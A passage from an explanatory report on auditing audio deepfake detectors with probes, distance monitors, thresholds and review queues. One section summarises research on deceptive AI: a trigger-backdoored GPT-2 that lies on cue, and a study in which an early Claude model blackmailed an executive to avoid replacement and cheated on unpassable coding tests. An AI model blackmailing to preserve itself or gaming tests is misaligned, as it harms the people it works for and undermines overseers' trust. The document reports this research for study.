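Suppose a layer has only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. If a recording produces activations of 3 and 1, the sum is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, which the formula converts to a 98% probability that the recording is fake. If the detector labels that recording "real", the auditor has found a conflict without needing the model to write any reasons.

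A distance monitor needs no examples of attacks or errors. It applies the Mahalanobis distance to a recording's activations. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) gives a version that treats each class separately:

1. Average the activations of the genuine training recordings, and separately those of the fake ones.
2. Compute one matrix Σ that describes how the activations vary around these averages.
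3. For a new recording, compute the squared distance to each average and keep the smaller one as the score.
4. Raise the alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a single activation averages 10 for genuine speech and 20 for fake speech, with a standard deviation of 2. A recording at 19 is half a standard deviation from the fake average and scores 0.25, so the monitor does not flag it. A recording at 30 is five standard deviations from the nearest average and scores 25. But a forgery at exactly 10 scores zero, because its activation matches the average for genuine speech.

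That last case is a known weakness. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), such monitors can fail because unfamiliar items produce the same activations as familiar ones, or because irrelevant activations obscure the differences between them. In one of its image examples, the overlap was so large that the distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) reports that the same monitor can do well on one pretrained image network and fail on another. An auditor therefore has to test a monitor on the detector in use.

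### Whether the evidence survives

*Watching the Wrong Thing*, the audit of AASIST and SSL-AASIST, directly tested whether evidence that a clip is fake remains in a detector's activations after an attack. It attacked fake clips until the detectors labelled them genuine, then applied probes trained on unattacked speech. On familiar recordings, a probe on one of AASIST's encoder layers still identified 86.5% of these clips as fake, and a probe on the first transformer layer of SSL-AASIST identified all of them.

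A plausible reason is that the attack can succeed by pushing the final scores across the threshold, without erasing the marks of synthesis that the early layers pick up.

On the newer collection, ASVspoof 5, the evidence faded in the later layers of the network. In AASIST, probes still found it in roughly 82% of flipped clips at the front end but in only 9% at the last layer before the output, so a probe on that last layer would have matched the wrong verdict nine times out of ten. If the dismissal recording came from an unfamiliar voice generator and someone had also attacked the detector, an auditor who looked only at the final layer would probably find nothing wrong.

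The 82% covers only fakes, so the value of reading the front end instead depends on how often the same probe labels genuine speech as fake. AASIST rejected about 70% of the genuine clips in that collection. If the front-end probe did the same, a "fake" reading would be only about 1.2 times as likely for an attacked fake as for a genuine clip, and would barely help the auditor tell the two apart.

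#### Ordinary mistakes

A detector can lose evidence even when nobody attacks it. The audit also applied probes to the last layer of each detector as it processed unattacked clips. On familiar data, the probes separated real from fake almost perfectly in both models. On the new collection, their AUROC stayed at 0.996 for SSL-AASIST but fell to 0.859 for AASIST.

Both detectors were rejecting large amounts of genuine speech, so a user would have seen the same problem in each, but the internal causes differed. SSL-AASIST still had nearly all the information it needed but used it badly, while AASIST had lost some of it. An experiment confirmed this by keeping each network fixed and refitting only its final step, which has 161 adjustable numbers, on labelled recordings from the new collection. The error rate fell from 28.7% to 3.0% for SSL-AASIST and from 37.4% to 23.0% for AASIST.

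AASIST lost information at two points. A probe on an earlier layer had an AUROC of 0.881, a probe on the last layer had 0.859, and the detector's own output had 0.776. The larger loss came at the output step, which applied old weights to new material.

SSL-AASIST's result may overstate how well it handles new recordings, because its front end, XLS-R, had already been trained on the source of ASVspoof 5's genuine recordings. According to the audit, In-the-Wild, a collection of found celebrity recordings, is a fairer test.

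*Evidence Subspace Projection* (2026) suggests why evidence can be missing from the start on new material. It measured how much different cues overlap with the direction that separates real from fake speech in two networks, XLS-R and HuBERT. Cues from silence scored above 10% in both networks on the ASVspoof 2019 test set, but below 0.5% on In-the-Wild. When a detector has learned to recognise fakes partly by their silences and a new generator handles silence differently, both the detector and a probe that reads its layers have little evidence to use.

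### How well a monitor separates attacks from harmless changes

The audit also tested distance monitors at 12 points in AASIST and 36 in SSL-AASIST. The results depend heavily on which harmless recordings the attacked ones must be distinguished from.

AASIST's best monitor distinguished attacked clips from untouched ones with an AUROC of 0.987. But harmless processing, such as saving a file as an MP3, also changes the sound, so the audit built a second comparison set of 13,685 harmlessly processed clips. About 87% had random noise as strong as the attack, and the rest were compressed or resampled. Against these clips, the same monitor's AUROC was 0.851. Part of its higher score therefore came from reacting to any change in the sound, but it could still recognise attacks.

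| Where the monitor reads | AUROC, attacks against untouched clips | AUROC, attacks against harmlessly processed clips |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST, last layer | 0.987 | 0.851 |
| AASIST, time branch | 0.983 | 0.830 |
| AASIST, frequency branch | 0.886 | 0.804 |
| AASIST, pooling in the time branch | 0.979 | 0.652 |
| AASIST, first encoder layer | 0.532 | 0.501 |
| SSL-AASIST, pooling in the time branch | 0.823 | 0.920 |

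The ranking of the two detectors reverses between the columns. A buyer who saw only the first column would choose AASIST's monitor, which is worse for recordings that have passed through a phone or an app. SSL-AASIST's monitor also kept its score on the new collection, at 0.919.

Oddly, SSL-AASIST's monitor did better on what should be the harder comparison. This may be because SSL-AASIST was trained with RawBoost, which adds artificial distortion to the recordings. Processed speech may therefore have been closer to the network's training data than untouched speech was.

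The fourth row shows how misleading the easier comparison, with untouched clips, can be within a single model. The pooling layer in AASIST's time branch scores 0.979 on that comparison, close to the best monitor, but 0.652 against processed clips. In SSL-AASIST, the useful signal came from the small network that follows XLS-R and holds about 0.1% of the parameters. XLS-R's own layers reacted to harmless processing as well as to attacks.

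All of these figures concern attacks, but the auditor wants to know about errors. When AASIST made mistakes on familiar data that had not been attacked, every monitor was worse than plain confidence at flagging them. A distance monitor is therefore more useful for checking whether someone has tampered with the dismissal recording than for checking whether the detector is right about it.

A threshold that works for clean audio can also flag most processed files. The processed clips included no real telephone calls, rooms or microphones, so 0.851 and 0.920 probably overstate performance in casework.

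### Why an accurate probe need not show what drives the verdict

An accurate probe that decodes "fake" from a detector's activations shows that the information is present at that layer, but the rest of the network may never use it. An auditor would need more evidence to claim that the detector recognised the forgery and ignored it.

In *Watching the Wrong Thing*, a probe on AASIST's frequency branch classified 98.8% of unattacked clips correctly. The paper then used two directions to alter the activations while the detector was running. The first, the average for fakes minus the average for genuine speech, clearly affects the verdict. Adding it to genuine clips cut the detector's probability of "genuine" from 0.997 to 0.015, and subtracting it from fake clips raised that probability from 0.107 to 0.885.

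The second direction came from the probe's weights. In a test with larger changes of equal size, the class-average direction lowered the detector's probability of "genuine" to 0.033. The probe was nearly perfect, but its direction left the probability at 0.997, about the same as a random direction did (0.999).

The cause lies in how a probe chooses its weights, which are roughly

*w* ≈ Σ⁻¹(μ_fake − μ_genuine)

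The matrix Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of activations that vary a lot. Suppose two activations vary independently, and both are higher on average for fakes than for genuine speech. The first is higher by 10 and has a variance of 100, while the second is higher by 1 and has a variance of 0.25. The probe gives the first a weight of 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1 and the second a weight of 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, because the second distinguishes fakes from genuine speech more reliably. If the later layers of the detector use only the first, pushing along the probe's direction barely changes the activation they use.

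The example is not typical of every layer. Repeating the test gave six valid comparisons across the two detectors. The probe's direction had no effect in two of them and a weaker effect than the class-average direction in the other four. In a further case, at SSL-AASIST's last layer, the probe's direction seemed to control the verdict, but random directions flipped it too.

Another experiment can show which parts of a network matter by replacing one clip's activations with those of a clip from the other class and measuring how far the verdict moves. In SSL-AASIST's time branch, the effect was 0.895, but random numbers with a similar average and spread produced 0.645, leaving 0.250 for the content of the activations. The frequency branch contributed 0.008. In AASIST, the two branches contributed almost equally, at 0.306 and 0.312. Findings about where one detector makes its decision can therefore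 be wrong for a closely related one.

An auditor can still use a probe as an alarm, since an alarm only has to correlate with errors. But these problems limit what the auditor can claim afterwards. For example, the auditor could report that a classifier found traces of synthesis in the network's activations, but not that the detector knew the voice was fake.

### When a language model's answer and activations disagree

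Audio language models have activations, but most research on reading activations has been done on text models. In that work, researchers found that a probe could sometimes distinguish true statements from false ones even when the model's answer was wrong. Some described this mismatch as lying.

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined that description with two small models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. They sorted the disagreements by how sure each side was:

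- Confabulation, in which the model gives a confident wrong answer and the probe is unsure.
- "Deception", in which the model is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right. The term carries no claim about the model's intentions.
- Heterogeneity, in which the probe does better on some questions and the model's own answers do better on others.

Most disagreements were of the first and third kinds. Confident contradictions were rare on two of the three question sets. Only CREAK, a collection of true and false claims, produced a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many mistakes on it. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, because their predictions were less confident on questions that the models answered wrongly.

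Combining the probe with the model's answers also improved accuracy. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%, while a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%. An auditor can therefore treat a probe as a second opinion that has its own errors. These models are old and far weaker than current ones, so the proportions may have changed, but the three categories are still useful for checking claims that a model "knew" better.

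Other researchers train probes to recognise conflict itself. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses pairs of statements, one that agrees with what a model has learned and one that contradicts it. The two kinds form separate clusters in the model's activations, which a probe tells apart. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) applies a probe to each token (a word or piece of a word) as the model reasons. Very few tokens show conflict, so training gives them extra weight to keep the probe from always predicting "no conflict".

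This is closer to an internal version of the silent alarm, but a model can also meet conflicting information and settle it correctly.

### Residual rank as a sign of lying

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) looked for a sign that a model is giving a false answer to a question it can answer correctly. Here, "lying" means only giving such an answer, and "knowing" means only being able to give the correct one.

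The measure is residual rank. At each layer, a language model holds a table of activations with one row for each token. A standard calculation breaks the table into independent directions and gives each a strength, called a singular value and written σ, from the strongest to the weakest. Residual rank is the share of the total strength that lies outside the top eight, averaged over the layers:

Residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) ÷ (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …)

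Suppose the residual rank left out the top two directions instead of the top eight. If one table has strengths of 6, 3, 0.5 and 0.5, the last two make up 1 out of 10, so its residual rank is 0.1. If a second table has strengths of 4, 2, 2 and 2, the last two make up 4 out of 10, so its residual rank is 0.4. The second table is harder to summarise in a few directions. Nyoma's idea is that a model has more competing structure in its activations when it produces a falsehood while having the truth available.

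A lie is also a wrong answer, so the study needed to control for wrong answers. Nyoma trained one GPT-2 model to answer wrongly when a trigger appeared in the prompt and correctly otherwise. A second model, the "naive liar", learned only the wrong answers and had no right ones to suppress.

| Condition | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| Wrong answer after the trigger | 0.165 | 0.178 |
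| Wrong answer from the naive liar | 0.077 | 0.078 |

The triggered lies had 2.1 to 2.3 times the residual rank of the naive liar's identical answers. Nyoma concludes that residual rank rises because an answer conflicts with the model's knowledge, not because the answer is wrong.

That conclusion doesn't account for prompt length. As the study describes its conditions, only the lying model's prompts contain the trigger, so they are longer. Length strongly affects this measure. A table with eight rows or fewer has a residual rank of exactly zero, because eight directions capture all of it, and in a short question a few extra tokens alone could raise the figure.

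Nyoma tested the effect of length on another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using instructions to lie that were longer than the plain questions. Padding the plain questions to equal length cut the ratio between lies and honest answers from 1.49 to 1.33, but the lie still scored higher on all 20 facts. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, though the padding was a repeated word, which may add fewer new directions than normal text does. The ratio of 2.1 to 2.3 has not been checked this way.

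Other limits matter more to an auditor:

- The models are small, from 117 million to 7 billion parameters.
- Most of the lies came from instructions, such as staying in character in a story where the right answer is wrong. In one experiment two models invented their own lies to win a bluffing game, and those lies also had higher residual rank than true answers to the same questions.
- The comparisons are mostly paired. The measure picks the lie out of two answers to the same question, one honest and one not. An auditor with one verdict on one recording has no honest twin to compare it with.
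- In Qwen2.5-1.5B, honest mistakes on hard questions also had raised residual rank, 0.208 against 0.176 for correct answers. In that model the measure partly reflects uncertainty. The larger models separated lies from such mistakes better.

Nyoma also tested whether a direction that separates lies from honest answers could be used to turn one into the other. Adding it to honest answers produced no coherent lie in eight attempts, and subtracting it never restored the truth. Like the probe on AASIST's frequency branch, the direction was informative but did not control the output.

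### A lying model and a misled one

Unlike a lying model, a detector misled by a forgery may not have the right answer available. A method's success at catching lies therefore doesn't show that it will help an auditor catch the detector's errors.

The control in *Rift*, the naive liar, is wrong and has no access to the truth, so it is the closer match to a misled detector. In the smaller model, its residual rank was 0.077, compared with 0.076 for correct answers, so this measure did not distinguish a model that was merely wrong from one that was right.

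The attacked detectors fall somewhere between the lying model and the naive one. On familiar recordings, AASIST's early layers still held evidence of the forgery when its output was "real", which is closer to the lying model. On unfamiliar recordings, almost none of that evidence reached the last layer. Nobody has yet measured residual rank in an audio model under either condition.

#### Conflicting evidence in a small language model

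*Internal Verdicts Track Evidence* (Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache, 2026), published in a University of New Mexico journal, comes closer to the misled case. It examines Qwen3.5-4B with a "Jacobian lens", a tool that translates a middle layer's activations into the words they make the model more likely to produce. The researchers measured the weight on words of support such as "true", refutation such as "false", and hedging such as "maybe".

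The experiment used 20 prompts for each of three conditions. In the initial results, when a reliable source stated a fact and a weaker source denied it, refutation was up to 4.7 orders of magnitude higher than on plain factual prompts. This increase shrank towards the output, as if the model were suppressing a verdict. When the user stated a false belief, hedging dominated.

All three findings largely failed the team's own controls. When the team kept the wording but changed the content so that both sources agreed, refutation still rose by 2.4 to 3.5 orders of magnitude, so most of the effect came from the phrasing. Hedging was just as strong for true beliefs as for false ones. When the model could continue writing, it stated its verdict openly in 17 of 20 cases, so it had not suppressed it.

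The balance between refutation and support was the only measure that held up. When the wording was identical, it leaned towards refutation in 18 of 20 conflicting cases and towards support in 17 of 20 agreeing ones. It also leaned slightly more towards refutation for false beliefs than for true ones.

The surviving result is discouraging for auditors. The disputed claims were true, but the model gave too much weight to the last source. Its activations leaned towards "false", and its output was often "false" as well. The study covers one small model and 20 prompts per condition, but it shows that a misled model's activations and output can agree on the wrong answer.

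#### Facts that change sides during a conversation

Even a probe that starts out accurate can later reverse true and false. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes for factual accuracy on general yes-or-no questions and applied them to Gemma 3 as conversations went on. In one conversation, the model played a character that described the power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. By the end, the activations represented false answers about the topic as factual and true ones as non-factual, but still represented general science facts as factual.

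The flip happened even though the team had trained the probe to withstand a simpler trick, in which the user declares an "opposite day" and asks for reversed answers. Replaying a script written by another model had much the same effect, so the model did not need to have taken part in the conversation.

A probe could therefore work well when an auditor checks it on general facts and still give reversed readings on the disputed matter. The study used text, so its relevance to audio language models is uncertain. Its findings are still a reason to ask for a verdict in a fresh session, before the model has read pages of argument about whether the manager's voice is genuine.

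### Emotion representations and a different kind of panic

Some research on activations uses "panic" in a sense unrelated to incoherent reasons. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) searched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for activation patterns that correspond to 171 emotion words.

For each emotion, the researchers had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. They fed the stories back into the model, averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. The result was a list of numbers for each emotion, called an emotion vector. The strength of a vector at any moment shows how closely the model's activations match that emotion concept.

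The team then tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by adding them to the activations, a method called steering. In one scenario, the model works as an email assistant, learns that another system will replace it, and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Steering it slightly towards the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and steering it equally in the opposite direction lowered it to zero. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), these tests used an early, unreleased version of the model, and the released version rarely behaves this way.

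A second test used programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated in about 5% of attempts when the team strongly suppressed the "desperate" vector, and in about 70% when they strongly boosted it. In one example with the vector boosted, the model methodically analysed the tests, found a shortcut and used it, with no visible sign of desperation in its text. Suppressing the "calm" vector also made the model cheat more, but its text filled with capital letters and outbursts.

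Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring these vectors while a model is in use and sending its output to a human when one becomes unusually active. Such a monitor could be useful to an auditor because it could react to a problem that the written reasons do not reveal.

Steering shows that adding a vector can cause a behaviour, but not that the vector can warn of it. To work as an alarm, the vector must rise by itself when the output is bad and stay low when it is good. The team has some evidence that the vector rises with bad output. Across six versions of the blackmail prompt, with 50 runs each, the "desperate" vector tended to be more active where blackmail was more common. They did not calculate a hit rate or a false alarm rate, and none of the tasks involved forensic verdicts.

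The use of stories also makes it uncertain what the vectors represent. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated this kind of analysis without a language model, using fixed lists of numbers that record which words tend to occur together. Averages of these lists distinguished 12 emotions in stories that never named them, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Much of what looks like an internal emotion concept could therefore come from vocabulary. Barenholtz notes that this criticism does not apply to the steering results, which remain the stronger evidence.

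Emotion vectors are patterns in activations, while the panic in *SARA* is a pattern in text, and either can occur without the other. The model that cheated under the "desperate" vector wrote orderly text that led to the cheating, so a check for incoherent reasons would not have flagged it. Background noise can make a detector's reasons incoherent, and nobody has shown that any emotion vector is active when this happens. Anthropic's researchers say their study does not address whether a model feels anything.

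The nearest link between the two is a "panicked" vector, which became active when the model encountered contradictory data. In one example, the model had counted 21 customers in a document that gave the total as 20. A recording with inconsistent features might have a similar effect on an audio language model. But the vectors also respond to emotions in the material a model reads. The "desperate" vector rose when Claude processed desperate emails from other people. If an audio language model works the same way, a genuine recording of a frightened manager could trigger a warning even though the model's verdict is right.

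## Setting the threshold and ordering the review queue

An auditor who has scores from a model's reasons, confidence or activations still has to decide which files to open. They can set a threshold and review every file that scores above it, or rank the files by score and review as many from the top as time allows.

A threshold suits a single case. The examiner has nothing to rank the dismissal recording against, so they need a rule chosen in advance. But nobody knows how many alarms the rule will produce. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) set thresholds by the same procedure for five groups of 1,000 medical images, and the share of images that went to a radiologist still ranged from 22.9% to 39.3%.

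A ranked queue suits a laboratory with many files and a fixed number of reviewers. The workload is known, but reviewers get the same number of files whether there are many errors or none. AASIST misclassified about 38% of the clips in the newer speech collection, ASVspoof 5. If reviewers had opened 10% of the collection, they would have seen only about a quarter of the errors, even with a perfect ranking.

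### Why a good ranking can come with a bad threshold

In the audit of AASIST and SSL-AASIST, AASIST's best distance monitor ranked attacked clips above harmlessly processed ones fairly well (AUROC 0.851), but with a threshold fitted on clean studio audio, it flagged 73% of the processed clips.

Both figures can be true because processing raises the scores of harmless clips, and attacks usually raise scores further. Suppose clean clips score 1 to 3, processed clips 5 to 7 and attacked clips 8 to 10. A threshold of 4 separates clean clips from attacked ones but also flags every processed clip. Raising the threshold to 7.5 separates the processed clips from the attacked ones.

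The auditor can test how well the monitor works with a suitable threshold by fixing the false alarm rate and counting the attacks the monitor catches. The table shows the results for four places in AASIST. The last two columns use MP3 files as the harmless clips.

| Where the monitor reads | False alarms, threshold from clean audio | Attacks caught at 5% false alarms | Attacks caught at 10% false alarms |
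|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 73% | 60.8% | 69.2% |
| Time branch | 74% | 52.4% | 64.6% |
| Frequency branch | 23% | 47.1% | 57.0% |
| Pooling in the time branch | 84% | 30.7% | 37.9% |

The last layer catches more attacks than the frequency branch at the same false alarm rate, but a buyer who looked only at the first column would choose the frequency branch. The last layer still misses about two attacks in five. It does slightly worse when the harmless clips contain random noise, catching 54.8% at a 5% false alarm rate.

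#### When a new threshold helps

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, found a similar problem with SSL-AASIST's verdicts. They applied the threshold that worked best on ASVspoof 2019 to In-the-Wild, the collection of celebrity recordings. The detector rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech and accepted only 0.3% of the fakes. A better threshold for the new recordings would have made both error rates 11.2%.

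Moving a threshold can't improve a poor ranking. Zhou and Wang prove that no adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order can change the available combinations of missed fakes and false alarms.

In *When Normality Shifts*, Niekurzak, Kozuch and colleagues (2026) built a distance score from genuine speech alone and set its threshold to flag 1% of genuine recordings. On test recordings from the same collection, ASVspoof 2019, it flagged 0.61% of genuine recordings and 60% of fakes. On a 2021 collection with other voice generators and more compression, it flagged 20.2% of genuine recordings and 74.8% of fakes. When they reset the threshold to give 1% false alarms on the new material, it flagged only about 1.5% of fakes, barely more than the rate for genuine recordings.

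#### Thresholds without labelled recordings

A laboratory that lacks labelled recordings might set the threshold so that the alarm fires on the top 1% of incoming files. This works only if nearly all incoming files are genuine. If 5% are fake, the top 1% can hold at most a fifth of the fakes. In simulations by Niekurzak and colleagues on the familiar collection, the rule caught 70.7% of fakes when it set the threshold from genuine speech alone, but 17.2% when 5% of the incoming files were fake. A rule based on the median score and the typical spread around it did better, catching 62.3%.

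Zhou and Wang tested a method that treats the top quarter of scores as genuine and the bottom quarter as fake, then places the threshold between them. On In-the-Wild, where 63% of recordings were genuine, it lowered the average of the two error rates from 39.5% to 24.4%. On a collection that was 96% fake, the detector accepted every fake with the threshold it set. Setting a threshold without labels therefore requires some knowledge of what share of the recordings are fake, which a laboratory with disputed recordings may not have.

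### What an alarm means at different base rates

Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 recordings and uses the AASIST monitor at a 5% false alarm rate, where it catches about 61% of attacks. The table gives the expected results, rounded to whole recordings.

| Attacked recordings | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Alarms that are justified | Silent files that are attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
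| 10 (1%) | 6 | 4 | 50 | 11% | 0.4% |
| 100 (10%) | 61 | 39 | 45 | 58% | 4.4% |
| 200 (20%) | 122 | 78 | 40 | 75% | 9.3% |

If 1% of recordings are attacked, reviewers open 56 files to find 6 attacks. The laboratory should expect any given alarm to be false and shouldn't treat it as a finding against whoever supplied the recording. Reviewers who dismiss eight false alarms for every real one may stop looking carefully. When the alarm doesn't go off, the chance of an attack drops only from 1% to 0.4%, because attacks were already rare.

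If 20% of recordings are attacked, as might happen in a laboratory that receives mostly disputed ones, three in four alarms are justified and every alarm deserves a full examination. But the monitor misses 78 attacks, and about one in 11 unflagged recordings has been attacked, so the laboratory needs another check before it clears them.

Most alarms are correct once about 7.6% of recordings are attacked. These counts exclude the detector's ordinary mistakes, which this monitor is poor at flagging.

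Laboratories rarely know their base rate. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) propose stating the assumed base rate with any reported share of justified interventions. A laboratory could do this with a table like the one above, covering the range of base rates it considers plausible.

### Whether disagreement between detectors improves the queue

A laboratory that runs several detectors on each file could review the files on which they disagree most. Bernardino and Aparicio compare this with ordering files by predictive uncertainty, the entropy of the detectors' average probability. That entropy is the sum of the detectors' average individual uncertainty and the disagreement between them, which measures model uncertainty. Ordering by disagreement alone therefore ignores the uncertainty that the detectors share.

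Suppose three detectors give one recording probabilities of 60%, 55% and 50% of being genuine. The entropy of their average is 0.69, near the maximum, but the disagreement is only 0.003. They give a second recording 99%, 99% and 70%, so its entropy is lower, at 0.34, but its disagreement is higher, at 0.10. A queue ordered by disagreement puts the second recording first, although the average probability for the first recording is close to 50%.

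#### Why more detectors may not help

Disagreement could still be useful if it revealed that a recording was unfamiliar and therefore more likely to mislead the detectors. Bernardino and Aparicio study this with a mathematical model in which each detector's score is the sum of three things:

- a contribution of fixed size that points to the correct label
- ambiguity in the recording, which affects every detector equally and has variance *s*²
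- the detector's own random noise, which has variance τ₀² on ordinary recordings and a larger variance, τ₁², on unfamiliar ones

Wide scatter among the scores suggests that the recording is unfamiliar. But the verdict comes from the average score, and averaging over *M* detectors divides the variance of their own noise by *M*. With many detectors, the noise largely cancels out, even on unfamiliar recordings. For any given average score, the model yields this limit:

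Extra error probability on unfamiliar recordings ≤ 0.23 × (τ₁² − τ₀²) ÷ (*M* × *s*²)

Knowing the scatter can change the estimated error probability by no more than this limit. With *s* = 0.5, τ₀ = 0.3 and τ₁ = 0.9, values from the study's simulations, the limit is 22 percentage points for three detectors, 6.6 for ten and 1.3 for 50. Adding detectors makes it easier to recognise an unfamiliar recording, but recognising one becomes less useful for judging whether the verdict is wrong.

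The simulations covered 40 combinations of ensemble size (3 to 50 detectors) and noise, each repeated 200 times. Bernardino and Aparicio kept the verdicts fixed and changed only the order of the queue. They measured error capture, the share of all wrong verdicts that fell within the top 10% of files. In all 40 combinations, error capture was lower when ranking by disagreement alone than when ranking by entropy, by 13 to 65 percentage points. Where the noise differed most between ordinary and unfamiliar recordings, the gap grew from 13 points with three detectors to 57 with 50.

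Adding scatter to entropy barely helped. A score derived from the mathematical model used both and captured at most 3.7 points more errors than entropy alone.

The study did not test any trained detectors. Its simulations don't directly test its theorem, because the theorem concerns detectors that average their raw scores, while the simulated ones average their probabilities. The model also assumes that each detector's own noise is independent of the others', which may not hold for real detectors trained on the same collection of fakes.

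#### Results from trained models

The thyroid study gives some support from real networks. It trained five of them and measured the error rate among the images left after the most uncertain ones went to review, averaged over every possible queue size. Ordering the images by disagreement gave an average of 0.045, compared with 0.031 for ordering by plain confidence, so disagreement was the worse guide.

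Gardoș also found that entropy detected errors on political images better than disagreement between separately trained networks did. For ResNet-18, entropy had an AUROC of 0.992, compared with 0.884 for the variance between networks. But the variance between repeated runs of one network did slightly better than entropy, at 0.997. The test had only 600 images, of which ResNet-18 misjudged about 30, so small differences mean little.

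Disagreement may be more useful as a second check on confident verdicts. Among verdicts with about 90% confidence, Gardoș found that images with above-median variance had error rates 2.5 to 3 percentage points higher than the others. At lower confidence, variance added almost no information about errors. A laboratory could order its main queue by entropy and reserve a few places for confident verdicts on which its detectors disagree.

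Entropy isn't always the best score either. For a single detector with two labels, it ranks items in the same order as confidence, so it fails on new material in the same way. *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors* (2026) tested a score for how strongly a detector responds to who is speaking. This score predicted AASIST's errors better than entropy did, with an AUROC of 0.954 versus 0.936 on ASVspoof 2019 and 0.843 versus 0.813 on ASVspoof 2021.

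### Choosing harmless recordings for comparison

A false alarm rate depends on which recordings count as harmless. If the alarm is meant to detect tampering, the harmless recordings should be ones that nobody attacked. If it is meant to detect wrong verdicts, they should be recordings known to be genuine or fake that the detector judged correctly. Both sets should have been through the same kind of processing as the disputed files.

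Phone calls lose much of the original sound. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* describes how Podonos imitates this loss in a test set. One version of each clip keeps only frequencies between 300 and 3,400 Hz and passes through one of five codecs (compression methods) for landline, older mobile and internet calls. Another keeps 50 to 7,000 Hz and passes through one of four codecs for 4G and 5G calls. A laboratory can process its own genuine recordings in the same way.

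The amount of compression matters as much as the type. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), a detector's error rate on ASVspoof 2019 was 0.34% on the original files, 0.38% after ordinary compression at 96 kilobits per second, and 7.97% at 12 kilobits per second. A comparison set of only lightly compressed files would not have revealed this problem. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) reports that AASIST and two other detectors consistently gave high fake scores to genuine speech that had been heavily compressed.

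The comparison set should also include recordings that somebody has cleaned up. *What Counts as Real?* (2026) found that detectors often mistake the marks of harmless speech restoration for signs of a fake. *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences* (2026), a study of Brazilian political speech, used three enhancement programs on 2,000 genuine recordings and compressed a sample of the results as MP3 and OGG files. But it added background chatter only to fakes. If an auditor used that collection, a monitor that merely reacted to added chatter could look like a good detector of fakes.

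Software can't reproduce everything about a real room and microphone. In the dismissal case, the examiner could record several people speaking in the same meeting room, on the same model of phone, and send the files through the same messaging app. If the manager agrees to take part, the examiner could also see how the monitor responds to that voice.

A detector with an acceptable overall false alarm rate can have an unacceptable rate on a particular kind of recording. The detector from Niekurzak and colleagues wrongly flagged between 18.5% and 25.3% of genuine clips, depending on the codec. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026) set thresholds for 16 video detectors to give 5% false alarms overall. On one collection, all 16 had a higher rate when the person on screen was not speaking, and on two others 15 of the 16 did. The laboratory should therefore calculate the rate separately for each codec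 and recording condition it expects to see.

#### How many recordings a threshold needs

Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, calculates how many harmless examples are needed to support a claim about false alarms. To claim with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, an auditor needs at least 59 harmless recordings and must use their highest score as the threshold. With 59 recordings, that threshold is too low only if every score falls below the level that 5% of harmless recordings exceed, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%.

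A claim of 1% needs at least 299 recordings, and a claim of 0.1% needs 2,995. With more recordings than the minimum, the auditor can choose a lower threshold and catch more attacks. For example, an auditor with 150 recordings can use the third-highest score as the threshold for a 5% claim.

The recordings must be independent, so 59 clips cut from one phone call are not enough. They must also resemble future cases, which means the laboratory needs a new set after a detector update or a change in the kind of recordings it receives.

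Meeting the minimum doesn't make the hit rate stable. On one set of industrial images, Deng set the threshold three times, each time with a different sample of 150 harmless images and a 10% target. The detector's AUROC changed by only about 0.006, but the share of defects it caught ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%.

### Letting costs set the budget

A laboratory has no reason to choose a 5% false alarm rate just because studies use it. Raising the AASIST monitor's false alarm rate from 5% to 10% increases the share of attacks it catches from 60.8% to 69.2%. The value of that gain depends on how common attacks are and how serious false alarms and missed attacks are.

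In a laboratory where 1% of recordings are attacked, the higher rate catches about one more attack per 1,000 recordings and adds 50 false alarms, or 59 per extra attack calculated from unrounded figures. In a laboratory where 20% are attacked, it catches 17 more attacks per 1,000 recordings and adds 40 false alarms, or 2.4 per extra attack. The change is worthwhile if missing an attack is worse than 59 unnecessary reviews in the first laboratory, or 2.4 in the second.

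*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that the harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. If an alarm on the dismissal recording leads only to another examination, a false one wastes some hours of work, while a missed forgery could decide the lawsuit. That favours allowing more false alarms. If the laboratory would reject the recording because of the alarm, a false one could make an honest employee lose the case, and the laboratory would have to allow far fewer.

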